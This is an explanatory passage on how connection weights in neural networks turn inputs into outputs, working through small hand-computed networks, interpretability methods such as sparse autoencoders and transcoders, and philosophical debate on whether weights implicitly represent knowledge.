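# How connection weights drive neural networks, and what they implicitly represent

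## How a network's weights turn inputs into outputs

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. People set the weights by hand only in small teaching examples. Otherwise, a training procedure sets them by working through examples of the task, and they stay fixed after training. The network's output for a new photograph or sentence then depends on its weights and on a few lines of arithmetic that are nearly the same for every unit.

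The idea goes back to a simplified model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943. In the 1980s psychologists and philosophers took up such networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists assume that all the units calculate much the same simple function, so intellectual ability must depend mainly on how the weights are set. This raises the questions of whether a trained network's weights carry knowledge of the task and how anyone could read it. Anyone with a copy of a network can print out its weights, but a list of several million numbers explains very little, and most accounts of networks describe the activity the weights produce more than the weights themselves.

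### Units and layers

A unit takes in a list of numbers and gives out one number. Miikkulainen (2011), in *Weight*, a short reference entry, describes the first step: multiply the activation of each incoming unit by the weight on its connection, then add up the results. Most networks add one more number, the bias, which does not depend on the input. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a bias b, the sum is

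z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies a fixed function f, its activation function, to z, and the result f(z) is the unit's activation on that input. Activity in the sending unit raises the sum if the connection's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative, which connectionists compare to inhibition between nerve cells. The bias makes the unit easier or harder to switch on. One can treat the bias as the weight on a connection from a dummy unit whose value is always 1, so much of what holds for weights holds for biases too.

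The chapter *Neural Networks* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of a unit with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) and bias 0.5 that receives the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1). The sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The unit's activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and it turns 0.87 into about 0.70. Perhaps the most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is simpler. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero.

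Units usually sit in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input, one or more hidden layers work on them, and the output layer gives the answer. In a feedforward network activity flows only forwards, and in the standard arrangement every unit receives the activations of all the units in the layer before. Writing out a separate sum for each hidden unit soon gets tedious, so people collect the weights in a table, the weight matrix W, and write the whole layer in one line:

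h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, b is the list of biases (one for each hidden unit), and h is the list of hidden activations. The function f applies to each sum separately. The entry in row j and column i of W is the weight on the connection from input i to hidden unit j, so row j holds all the weights on the connections into hidden unit j.

*How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (O'Brien and Opie, 2005) calls such a row a fan-in. Engineers often use "fan-in" for the number of incoming connections rather than the list of weights on them. Some texts write the product in the reverse order, as xW, so the fan-ins are the columns of the matrix.

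### A network small enough to work by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. The first hidden unit has incoming weights (1, −1), and the second has (−1, 1). The biases are zero and the activation function is ReLU. Both of the output unit's weights are 1, so it adds the two hidden activations.

Give this network the input (3, 1). The first hidden unit computes 1 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 2, which is positive and stays 2. The second computes (−1) × 3 + 1 × 1 = −2, which becomes 0. The hidden activations are (2, 0) and the output is 2. Other inputs go the same way:

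| Input | Sums in the hidden layer | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (4, 2) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 6) | (−5, 5) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| (5, 5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The output is always the absolute difference between the two inputs. If d is the first input minus the second, the hidden sums are d and −d, at most one of which is positive. ReLU keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so adding the results gives |d| = ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks pack many features into few units, used absolute value as a test task because this method is so simple. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU units, one for each sign. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the trained networks in that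 study had too few units for this and learned to share them.

The biases here are zero, so they have no effect. If both hidden biases were −1, the input (3, 1) would give the sums 1 and −3 and the output 1. The network would then output only the amount by which the difference exceeds 1.

Without the activation function, the hidden layer would pass on d and −d, the output unit would add them, and the answer would be 0 for every input. In general, layers with no activation function between them are equivalent to a single layer. If the first layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂ and adds b₂, the output is (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single layer with different weights. In the small network, W₂W₁ is (0, 0), so the output would not depend on the input.

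In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that a single unit of the early kind, which outputs either 0 or 1, cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This result held back research on neural networks for years. A network with a hidden layer can compute the function. *Neural Networks* gives an example with two hidden ReLU units, which both have incoming weights (1, 1) and have biases 0 and −1. The output unit, also a ReLU unit, has weights 1 and −2.

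The absolute-difference network solves the same problem with quite different weights. It outputs 1 when one input is 0 and the other is 1, and 0 when the inputs are equal, so the two networks agree on all four pairs of zeros and ones. But on (3, 1), the textbook's network has hidden activations 4 and 3, giving an output sum of 4 − 6 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The absolute-difference network outputs 2.

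### What the dot product measures

The operation inside each sum, which multiplies matching entries of the fan-in and the input and adds the products, is called the dot product. If each list of numbers is drawn as an arrow from the origin, the dot product equals the product of the arrows' lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when the arrows point in roughly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions.

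For this reason, people often describe the dot product as a measure of similarity, which it is for inputs of equal length. When inputs differ in length, both length and direction affect the result. The inputs (1, −1), (2, 0) and (3, 1) lie at 0, 45 and about 63 degrees to the fan-in (1, −1), but all three give a dot product of 2 because the inputs that match less closely are longer. A unit's activation alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the input was a close match or just a large one. Some changes to the input also have no effect on the dot product. Adding the same amount to both inputs of the small network moves the input vector at right angles to both fan-ins, so (3, 1), (4, 2) and (103, 101) all produce the same hidden activations.

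### Activation space

Activation space has one axis for each unit in a layer, and each input produces one point in it. For the small network's hidden layer, this space is a plane. The inputs can lie anywhere on their own plane, but their hidden activations all lie on the positive halves of the two axes or at the origin. An input lands on one axis if its first number is larger, on the other if its second is larger, and at the origin if the two are equal. The hidden layer therefore keeps which number is larger and by how much, but not the numbers themselves. The output unit keeps only the size of the difference.

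O'Brien and Opie studied networks that name the colour of a surface from the light it reflects. Each network has 61 inputs, one for the amount of light at each of 61 wavelengths, and three hidden units, so its hidden weight matrix has three rows of 61 weights. Its activation space has three dimensions, so it can still be drawn. After training, the points for different colours occupy separate regions that flat planes can divide.

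Townsend's philosophy thesis, *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), distinguishes activations from weights by how long they last. A pattern of activation lasts only until the next input arrives, while the weights persist and store whatever long-term knowledge the network uses to turn inputs into suitable outputs.

### How training finds the weights

A little algebra was enough to choose the small network's weights, but for most tasks nobody knows suitable weights in advance, so people usually find them by gradient descent. Every weight starts at a small random value. The network receives examples with known right answers, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from those answers as a single number, which is larger when the outputs are worse. The next step is to calculate how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. These slopes, one for each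 weight, make up the gradient, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass from the output to the earlier layers. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with fresh examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

Suppose that at some point in training the first hidden unit's fan-in is (0.9, −1) and everything else in the small network is already correct. The input (3, 1) now gives 1.7 when the answer should be 2. Raising the 0.9 a little would raise the output, so training increases that weight. The second hidden unit has a sum of −2 on this input, so its activation is zero. A slight change to its weights would leave the activation at zero, so this example does not change them.

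The weights start at random values so that hidden units can learn to compute different things. If two hidden units began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would produce the same output and receive the same correction at every step, so they would remain identical throughout training.

### Why two training runs end with different weights

Initial weights are random, so two runs on the same task start with different weights. The runs may also differ in the order of the examples, random alterations to the training images, and small hardware inconsistencies. In the small network, chance could determine which hidden unit ends up with the fan-in (1, −1) and which with (−1, 1). In 1993, Shultz and Elman complained that the pattern of weights varied from network to network on the same problem, which made diagrams of weights hard to learn from. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 colour networks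 to nearly perfect accuracy, compared the hidden weight matrices of every pair, and found correlations scattered around zero.

Changing a single weight at the start of training can lead a network to a different solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image-recognition network, changed one weight in one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. They then blended the trained networks by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, and blends along the way had a clearly higher loss than either network. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Reordering the units of one copy to match the other as closely as they could did not lower the loss of the blends. The copies therefore seem to differ in more than which unit does which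 job, although a better matching method might still find similarities that theirs missed.

Runs that end with different weights can perform about equally well. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text. Accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs were outliers. But the models did not always give the same answers to individual questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

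### Language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, also set during training. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each list has 768 numbers. The lists then go through 12 blocks of the same design, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). The feed-forward layer is the ordinary kind, with a hidden layer of 3,072 units, four times the length of the list.

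The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. Its weights are the entries of four matrices, which the network uses to compute how much each position draws on earlier ones and what information to carry across. Engineers often call these amounts "attention weights", which is confusing because they are activations and change with every input, while the matrix entries stay fixed.

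*On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) counts about 4D² weights in the attention layer of such a block and about 8D² in the feed-forward layer, where D is the length of each list. For GPT-2, that is roughly 2.4 million and 4.7 million weights per block, or 85 million in total across all twelve blocks.

Later models are far larger, and a much greater share of their parameters (weights, biases and any other numbers learned in training) can be in the feed-forward layers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger of its two models, with about 114.7 billion in feed-forward layers and just under 1 billion in attention. Only about 5.1 billion are active for any one token, because each block contains many alternative feed-forward layers and the model uses a few of them at a time. Most of the weights are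 stored at low precision, averaging 4.25 bits each, which allows only a small set of distinct values before scaling.

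## Why activations alone do not explain the computation

Most accounts of a network describe its activations, partly because there are far fewer activations than weights. At each position in the text, a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 has about 1,500 weights for every hidden activation. Activations are also easier to interpret, because anyone can collect the inputs that switch a unit on and look at what they have in common. O'Brien and Opie accept that activations can represent things, but they object that an explanation which stops at activations leaves out the computation.

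### From activations back to weights

Their argument begins with a definition of computation that falls between a narrow one and a broad one. The narrow definition covers only what digital computers do when they change symbols according to rules. It excludes analog methods, such as finding how far a particle has travelled by plotting its speed against time and measuring the area under the curve. Under the broad definition, a physical system computes whenever someone can map its states onto some function. But every physical system fits some function, so digestion would count as computation, and the word would no longer identify anything special about intelligent systems.

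O'Brien and Opie define a computation as a causal process that involves representations and whose course depends on their contents (what they stand for). In the speed example, the height of the curve at each moment stands for the particle's speed, and the area under the curve gives the right distance because the heights match the speeds.

On the usual account of neural networks, these representations are in the hidden layer. In the colour networks, similar spectra produce nearby points in activation space, and each colour has its own region. The relations among the activation patterns therefore match the relations among the spectra. O'Brien and Opie think this structural resemblance justifies treating the patterns as representations. Once the points are in separate regions, turning a region into a colour name is easy.

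The weights do the hard part, which is getting the points into those regions. When a spectrum arrives, the weights between the input layer and the hidden layer determine where its point lands. The same weights act on every spectrum, so they also determine the layout of the whole space. O'Brien and Opie call hidden patterns "the products, not the source, of processing". A hidden pattern that stands for red exists only after the first layer of weights has acted on the input, so its content cannot explain how the network produced it. They conclude that if a network computes, in their sense, its weights must represent something too, and they propose that the weights resemble typical inputs.

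Philosophers disagree about whether computation requires representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the view that it does is probably the most popular one in the philosophy of mind. On the rival "mechanistic" view, a system computes if its parts have the function of processing some variable according to a rule, whether or not the variable stands for anything. In *The role of representation in computation*, O'Brien and Opie (2009) replied to critics of representation that cognitive science cannot explain natural intelligence without it. Someone who prefers the mechanistic view can reject the conclusion that weights represent, but the weights still matter on that view, because the rule that turns inputs into hidden activations is f(Wx + b), and the weights and biases are the part of it that training sets.

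One objection to this argument is that a hidden pattern is also a cause. It is the input to the next layer, so its content could shape what happens there. O'Brien and Opie partly agree. They allow in a footnote that relations among hidden patterns affect later processing, and they conclude that activation patterns influence other networks and the mechanisms that control movement. This concession matters more for modern networks than for their colour networks, which have one hidden layer. Nearly every pattern inside a language model is the input to something later, so if an early block marks a word as a name, that can help explain what a later block does with it.

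The effect of a hidden activation pattern depends on the weights applied to it, so two networks with identical hidden activations can compute different functions. In the small absolute-difference network, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) produce the hidden patterns (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the output weights (1, 1) turn both into 2. If the output weights were (1, −1) instead, the hidden patterns would be the same, but the outputs would be 2 and −2, and the network would compute the signed difference.

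### Same activations, different weights

Recording the outputs as well as the hidden layers would separate those two networks, but a record of activations covers only the inputs that someone has tried. Suppose a unit has two inputs and no bias, and every training example has x₁ = x₂. The fan-in (1, 0) copies the first input and (0, 1) copies the second, so they give identical activations on every training example. On the input (3, 1), they give 3 and 1. Any other fan-in whose weights add up to 1 also gives the same activations on the training examples, but can give a different result on (3, 1). For example, (5, −4) gives 11.

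In general, two fan-ins w and v give the same sums on a set of inputs exactly when (w − v) · x = 0 for every input x in the set. Here w − v is (1, −1), which is at right angles to every input with equal entries. Adding (3, 1) to the examples would leave only one possible fan-in, so more varied data can reduce the ambiguity. But a unit with thousands of inputs needs data that vary in thousands of independent ways, and real data often don't. Neighbouring wavelengths in a reflectance spectrum, for example, usually have similar values. Zero outputs from a ReLU unit add to the ambiguity, because they show only that the sum was not positive.

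Training does not determine the individual weights either. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input on its connection, so if the two inputs are always equal, the two weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Suppose training has to make the weights add up to 1. A unit whose weights start at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one whose weights start at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). Both units fit the training data perfectly, but for the inputs (3, 1) they output 2.8 and 1.6.

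Activations can mislead even on inputs that researchers do record. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that reports two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It gets both right on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy property accounts for over 50% of the variation in activations and the hard one for only about 5%. Someone looking for the largest patterns in that layer would find the easy property but could well miss the hard one. The output weights would help because they determine which directions in the hidden layer affect the answers. With only two outputs, there are at most two such directions.

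Lampinen and colleagues also give a worst case from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the intermediate states look meaningless even though the computation is correct. It is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect simpler codes in brains and trained networks.

### Replacing layers with simpler parts

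Many researchers now study activations by breaking them into simpler pieces with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activations of the network they want to understand. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an autoencoder's task is to reproduce its own input. In the sparse kind, a penalty discourages more than a few hidden units from being active at once. If a is a layer's pattern of activation, a simple version computes

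s = ReLU(Ea + c)

r = Ds + d

Training adjusts E, c, D and d so that r stays close to a while most entries of s are zero. The list s is usually much longer than a. Each entry of s is a candidate feature, a property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in activation space. The matching column of D gives the direction. Training does not require features to make sense to people, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate each one and name it. Many do make sense, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

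A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes a layer's input and predicts that layer's output. Researchers can therefore replace every feed-forward layer with a transcoder and trace how one feature leads to another in the resulting replacement model. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also write to all the later ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

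*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underrated how big a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder models what the activations contain, so an awkward set of features can still describe them correctly, even though it may be little help in understanding the computation. A transcoder models how a layer computes, and it can give the right outputs by the wrong steps.

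Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that such a replacement has a different functional form from the network. Its layers are much wider and often use a different kind of unit, so it can perform computations that the network could not. This makes it hard to relate an explanation of the replacement to the network's own weights. The explanation does not show which weights to edit to change the network's behaviour, and there is little assurance that it will hold for unfamiliar kinds of input.

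### Right outputs by the wrong steps

Olah tested the worry on a network whose mechanism is known exactly. The network outputs the absolute value of each input entry, using two ReLU units per entry. Each entry of the training inputs was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder found the right mechanism from this data, with one feature for positive values of each entry and one for negative values.

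Olah then mixed in many copies of one particular input, p, which has 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that responds to p as a whole and adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The original network does not treat p specially. The transcoder learned to do so because its training penalised active features, and the correct mechanism needs three active features to handle p while the memorised one needs only one. The effect depended on both the repetition and the penalty.

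For example, if λ = 1, b = 2 and no other feature responds, the memorised feature correctly gives 1 for each of the first three outputs on p. If the first entry of p is lowered to 0.9, the original network gives (0.9, 1, 1). The memorised feature instead gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it adds the three entries and uses the same result, 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, for all three outputs.

The Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each output changes with each input, reveals this kind of mismatch. Near p, each of the original network's first three outputs depends only on its own entry, while the memorised feature makes each one depend on all three. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared, though the features for the three entries were still slightly off. Olah presents these results as very preliminary and warns against demanding an exact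 match in real networks, where features probably overlap and blur the Jacobian.

Wrong steps can also have causes other than repeated data. The blog post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built network with four inputs, each either 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ, and the second layer computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, using eight first-layer features as a lookup table and no active features in the second layer. The training data already included every input of the intended kind, so more of these inputs could not have exposed the error. Switching off the second-layer unit in the original network does expose it, because the network can't give the answer without that unit.

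The Jacobian test can be used on large language models even though nobody has a full account of one to check a transcoder against. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model. In one layer they examined closely, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely copied single units of the original layer scored about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. These other features also varied more between training runs. The 0.3 is hard to judge alone, since even a good transcoder might not get close to 1. But the gap between the two groups suggests that many features that help a transcoder predict outputs do not correspond to steps in the layer's computation.

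### What activation methods have found

Bushnaq and colleagues still credit these methods with significant advances in understanding intermediate representations. Šekrst and Geld discuss one example, in which researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using a cross-layer transcoder, the researchers found a "Texas" feature that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belonged to the transcoder, but the original model produced the answer, so a badly wrong account of the model's computation would probably have failed the test.

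This kind of check matters because replacement models reproduce the original model imperfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a replacement model built with cross-layer transcoders, running on its own, matches the original's top prediction on only about 50% of prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers copy the original's attention patterns and add corrections for the remaining difference.

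Transcoders also detect some patterns that individual units do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best single unit almost never did, although it is unclear how much the original model uses such features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test on a network with known features, where the directions found by transcoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders. Modelling the step from a layer's input to its output may therefore find features better than modelling the activations alone, though it risks getting the mechanism wrong.

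### Why a list of weights is not enough either

Adding the weights to the activations is not enough to explain how a network computes. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise objects and can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code. Anyone with a copy of the trained network has all of its millions of weights and can inspect every step it takes. That description is complete, yet nobody could use it to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

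Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a system requires a compact description of it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be more like Go, because so much of what people know about objects is arbitrary, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil. Attempts to shrink networks for ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, had mostly stalled at about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn, since the learning rules fit on a few pages.

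But studying how a network learns cannot replace studying what it learned. In the example with equal inputs, the same procedure and data produced units with fan-ins (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), which respond differently to the input (3, 1). Someone who has one of these units must look at its weights to find out which it is. Even if a whole network has no short description, its parts may still have one, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks.

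A good explanation of a network need not find a purpose for every weight. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The overlap created connections between features that had no useful relation to each other. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections were strong in both networks, but the accidental ones differed. The accidental connections still affect the outputs, and one hypothesis is that they help cause networks' mistakes on deliberately altered inputs. An explanation that leaves them out as noise therefore needs a check on how much the omission changes its predictions.

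An explanation of the weights should be a description much shorter than the weights that correctly predicts what the network will do on new inputs and after someone changes its parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes a related test for whether a system carries out an algorithm. Roughly, the steps of the algorithm must correspond to states of the system, so that changing a state has the effect the algorithm predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues hold that a full explanation should also be an algorithm someone could run in place of the network.

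None of this requires the weights to represent anything. The absolute-difference network easily meets the standard. One hidden unit measures how far the first input exceeds the second, the other measures the reverse, and the output unit adds them. If this account is right, changing the first hidden unit's fan-in from (1, −1) to (1, −2) will make that unit respond only when the first input is more than twice the second. The output for (5, 3) should then fall from 2 to 0, while the output for (1, 3) should stay at 2. The arithmetic confirms both.

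## What it means to say that weights represent something implicitly

We can explain the absolute-difference network from its weights without calling them representations. But connectionists usually say that a trained network's knowledge is in its weights, and many add that the weights represent it implicitly. They mean that the network's lasting structure contains the knowledge and affects what the network does, although no temporary state expresses that knowledge explicitly. For example, the absolute-difference network follows the rule "subtract the smaller number from the larger", but none of its activations represents that rule. The rule is present only in how the weights transform every input.

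The claim that weights represent something can be weak or much stronger. In its weakest form, it means that weights carry information about the task. Training changes the weights in ways that depend on the examples, so someone who understood the procedure could infer facts about the examples from the weights. The network need not use this information. In the earlier case of a unit whose two inputs were always equal in training, the final weights were 0.9 and 0.1. The gap of 0.8 between them records the gap between their random starting values, but it doesn't affect the unit's output when the two inputs are equal.

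A stronger claim is that weights store dispositions to respond. A disposition is what a thing would do under certain conditions, just as a dry sugar cube would dissolve in water. If a network answers "true" to "Dogs have fur", its weights give it the disposition to do so even while it is processing a different input. This is hard to deny, since the weights and biases fix the output for every input.

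The strongest claim is that weights have content, meaning they stand for something and can be right or wrong about it, as a street map is wrong about a bridge it puts in the wrong place. A network's output can be false, but it takes a further argument to show that the weights behind it are false too. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, complained that connectionists tend to skip this argument. Clark accepted that random starting weights do not usefully count as representations, so representation must begin at some point in training, and Stich asked when. If it grows with accuracy, it comes in degrees, unlike representation by the symbols of a conventional program. Stich also asked when, if ever, a network misrepresents a pattern it has learned.

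### Two pairs in four weights

Each weight usually contributes to many outputs, so it is hard to tell which weight caused a wrong one. Storing many items of knowledge in the same set of weights is called superposed storage. For example, a layer with two inputs, two outputs, no biases and no activation function can store two input-output pairs in its four weights. If the rows of its weight matrix are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the input (1, 1) produces (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1), and the input (1, −1) produces (2 − 1, 2 + 1) = (1, 3).

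This matrix is the sum of two parts, one for each pair. Each part is a matrix containing the product of every output number and every input number in the pair, divided by the squared length of the input, which is 2 for both pairs.

| Weight | From (1, 1) → (3, 1) | From (1, −1) → (1, 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
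| Row 2, column 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The first pair's part turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) and (1, −1) into (0, 0). The second pair's part turns (1, −1) into its paired output and (1, 1) into (0, 0). The parts don't interfere with each other because the two inputs are at right angles. Both pairs use all four weights. The 2 in the top left corner is the sum of 1.5 from one pair and 0.5 from the other, but the 2 alone doesn't reveal this split.

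Even so, we can change one pair without changing the other. Adding 1 to both weights in the top row gives a matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, −1), which sends (1, 1) to (5, 1). It still sends (1, −1) to (1, 3), because the two additions cancel on that input.

Overlapping inputs cause more trouble. Suppose training continues on one new example, in which (1, 0) should produce (0, 0). The second input is zero, so gradient descent changes only the first column, and it stops when that column reaches zero. The rows are now (0, 1) and (0, −1). The layer sends (1, 1) to (1, −1) and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so it has lost both old pairs. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. More careful training could not have preserved all three pairs, because (1, 0) is halfway between the two old inputs, so a layer that keeps the old pairs must send it halfway between their outputs, to (2, 2).

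The matrix alone does not show which pairs it stores. The original matrix also sends (1, 0) to (2, 2) and (0, 1) to (1, −1). If the task used those pairs instead, each would have its own column and they would share no weights. Whether storage is superposed therefore depends on both the weights and the inputs the task uses.

### Sixteen sentences in one network

Superposed storage is the basis of a well-known argument about beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) began with the everyday view that beliefs are separate causes. Inspector Clouseau might infer that the butler is lying because he knows the hotel is closed, because he knows the train is not running, or for both reasons. On the everyday view, there is usually a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion. A person can also forget where the car keys are without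 forgetting anything else.

They then trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output (68 weights and five biases) to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16. A second network was trained on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, but no particular part of it held the extra sentence.

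In such a network, many weights contribute to each answer and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored sentence "Dogs have fur" played a part in a given answer. They added that the many networks that store this sentence have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. They argued that if human memory works in the same way, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily understand them, but they did not argue that human memory does work this way.

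One objection was that the network might store its sentences separately in some way nobody had noticed. A computer, for example, can scatter a sentence across its memory and still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such separate storage in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but they wanted a reason to expect that discovery. The two-pair matrix shows that superposition does not rule out this kind of separateness, since subtracting the first pair's contribution removes the response to (1, 1) without changing the response to (1, −1).

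Their own network is a harder case because its inputs overlap. "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" each switch on eight input units, six of them shared, so a change aimed at one sentence would tend to affect the other. The same overlap probably helped the network get "Cats have legs" right.

Other critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of hidden activation, or a disposition to produce one. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a pattern lasts only while its input is present, whereas people hold beliefs for years without thinking about them. Dispositions last, but the disposition behind one answer is inseparable from those behind the others, so it cannot be active while the rest stay idle, as one of Clouseau's beliefs can.

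### Ramsey's challenge

In the 1990 argument, the network as a whole still represents the information that dogs have fur. Ramsey later questioned even this, first in a 1997 paper, *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?*, and then in a book, *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). The book presents what he calls the job description challenge, which requires anyone who describes a physical state as a representation to explain how it functions as one in the system. A theory of what the state means does not meet this challenge, because it assumes that the state is a representation.

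A conventional program that answers questions about a family can contain a model of the family tree, with a symbol for each person and links between them. It finds that two people are cousins by tracing the links. Its answers are right because the symbols stand for the people and the links match how those people are related.

A rule in a conventional program governs a particular step, and a programmer can point to the moment when the program applies it. No weight seems to govern a step this way, because each one contributes a little to a great many sums. According to *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007), the book's fifth chapter, the claim that weights represent rests on a supposed link between a system's dispositions and knowledge that it holds "inexplicitly". Ramsey thinks this confuses representing something with being disposed to do something. A sugar cube's structure disposes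 it to dissolve, but nobody explains the dissolving by what the structure represents. In the same way, the arithmetic already accounts for the network's answers about dogs and cats, and calling the weights representations of animals adds nothing to the explanation. In Stich's summary of this view, such talk is "explanatorily idle".

The philosopher William Bechtel pointed out that these arguments, if they worked, would count against many theories besides connectionist ones. Ramsey agreed, and concluded that the other theories had the problem too. In the book, he makes a similar complaint about internal states that count as representations only because they respond reliably to some stimulus, which include many of the activations that other philosophers call representations. He does not conclude that the theories are false, and he considers it an open empirical question whether brains use representations.

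O'Brien and Opie reply that weights do have a representational job, because they resemble the things the network deals with. One can also question the comparison between a rule and a single weight, since no single transistor governs a step in a conventional program either. In the two-pair matrix, it is fairer to compare a rule with one of the two parts. The first pair's part acts on (1, 1) and contributes nothing on (1, −1). If researchers can split real networks into parts with separate jobs, they can identify which part was responsible for which step.

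That would be a good answer to the 1990 argument, which was about whether stored items are separate. It would only partly answer the later challenge, because something can have its own job without standing for anything, as a fuse does in an electrical circuit.

### Tacit knowledge as a shared cause

In 1989 the philosopher Martin Davies defined a kind of knowledge that falls between following a written rule and merely behaving as if one did. He said a system has tacit knowledge of a theory if the causes inside the system mirror the theory's derivations. The idea came out of a debate about grammar. Noam Chomsky had suggested that speakers tacitly know rules they cannot state, and W. V. Quine asked in 1970 how anyone could tell which rules these were, since many sets of rules fit the same behaviour.

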